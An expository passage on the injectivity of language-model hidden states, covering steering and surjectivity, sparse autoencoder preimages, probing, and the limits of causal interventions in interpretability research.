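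A map can be injective on a finite set of inputs even if its preimages are large. The map x₁ + √2x₂ sends a whole line of points to each number, but no two points with integer coordinates have the same value, because √2 is irrational. Their values can still be close, as with (0, 0) and (99, −70), which have the values 0 and about 0.005.

In GPT-2 small, the embeddings of a 10-token prompt contain 7,680 numbers, while the final state at the last position contains 768. If the embeddings could be any vectors, the inputs with a given final state would typically form a set of at least 6,912 dimensions. But actual prompts are isolated points in the embedding space, and almost surely no two of them produce the same final state.

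Digital images are also finite in number, since each pixel usually has 256 possible values, but they are packed much more closely than prompts. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images of the size used in MNIST. A small change to one pixel gives another valid image, whereas any change to a prompt replaces, adds or removes a whole token. Two different images can therefore produce nearly the same activation even where exact collisions are unlikely.

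Which states have empty preimages also depends on whether the input must be text. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its hidden states. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost surely no prompt produces the resulting state. By contrast, *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that networks with layer normalisation before each component can almost always produce every output if their inputs may be any vectors.

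Mishra and colleagues conclude that making a model misbehave by steering does not prove that a prompt can do the same. That is correct, but their theorem does not rule out such a prompt either. The states that prompts produce are isolated points, so almost no vector matches one exactly. A prompt could still produce a state close enough to the steered one to cause the same behaviour.

### What a sparse autoencoder leaves open

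Researchers use sparse autoencoders to interpret hidden states. The encoder is usually a wide ReLU layer, trained so that only a few of its units, called features, are active for each state. A linear decoder then approximately reconstructs the state from those features. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept.

Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 numbers and activates 50 features. By the dimension count for a single layer, the exact feature values give 50 equations, so at least 4,096 − 50 = 4,046 dimensions are constrained only by inequalities. This calculation uses only the sizes, not measurements from a trained autoencoder.

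With 65,536 features, there are 65,486 inequalities, which may still leave a state little room to move. If the encoder's rows were random unit vectors and every inactive feature had a pre-activation of −s, a state could move about 15s in a typical direction within the 4,046 dimensions before another feature became active. A trained encoder's rows are not random, and its inactive features have different pre-activations, so the actual distance could be very different. For a given state and direction, it is easy to compute from the encoder's weights.

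The decoder's output, like a reconstructed image, does not show how large the preimage is. Even when the preimage is large, different texts can have different feature values, because text produces only finitely many hidden states and 50 exact real numbers can be enough to tell them all apart. A person who looks at the names and approximate values of the active features has much less information than those exact numbers provide.

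### Information that is present but unused

A probe is a small model trained to read some property of the input from a hidden state. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that, because of injectivity, a probe's failure cannot mean that the state has lost the information. But the theorem also holds for random weights, so even an untrained model preserves the whole prompt. The fact that a state contains some information is therefore no evidence that the model uses it.

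In one experiment, they ended 10,000 Wikipedia passages with the same request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The predicted next word was always "dog", but in Mistral-7B any two final states at the last position were at least 3.5 apart. The model uses this state only to predict the next token, yet the state contained information about the passage that didn't affect which word the model ranked first.

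To test whether a model uses some information, researchers can change part of a hidden state and check whether the output changes as expected. For example, if they think one part of the state stores a person's name, they can replace that part with the same part from another prompt and see whether the model gives the name from that prompt. This requires a map that identifies the relevant part of the state.

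*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that such tests become uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Under mild assumptions, including that different inputs give different hidden states, for any network and any algorithm with the same outputs, some map makes the network appear to implement the algorithm. In one experiment, language models had to name the recipient in sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". With flexible maps, even models with random weights, which could not do the task, matched the proposed algorithm in 100% of the tests.

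Allowing only linear maps avoids this problem, but it can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map to allow. They found that simpler maps were enough as training progressed, so finding the simplest map that works may reveal more about what a model has learned than finding out whether any map works.
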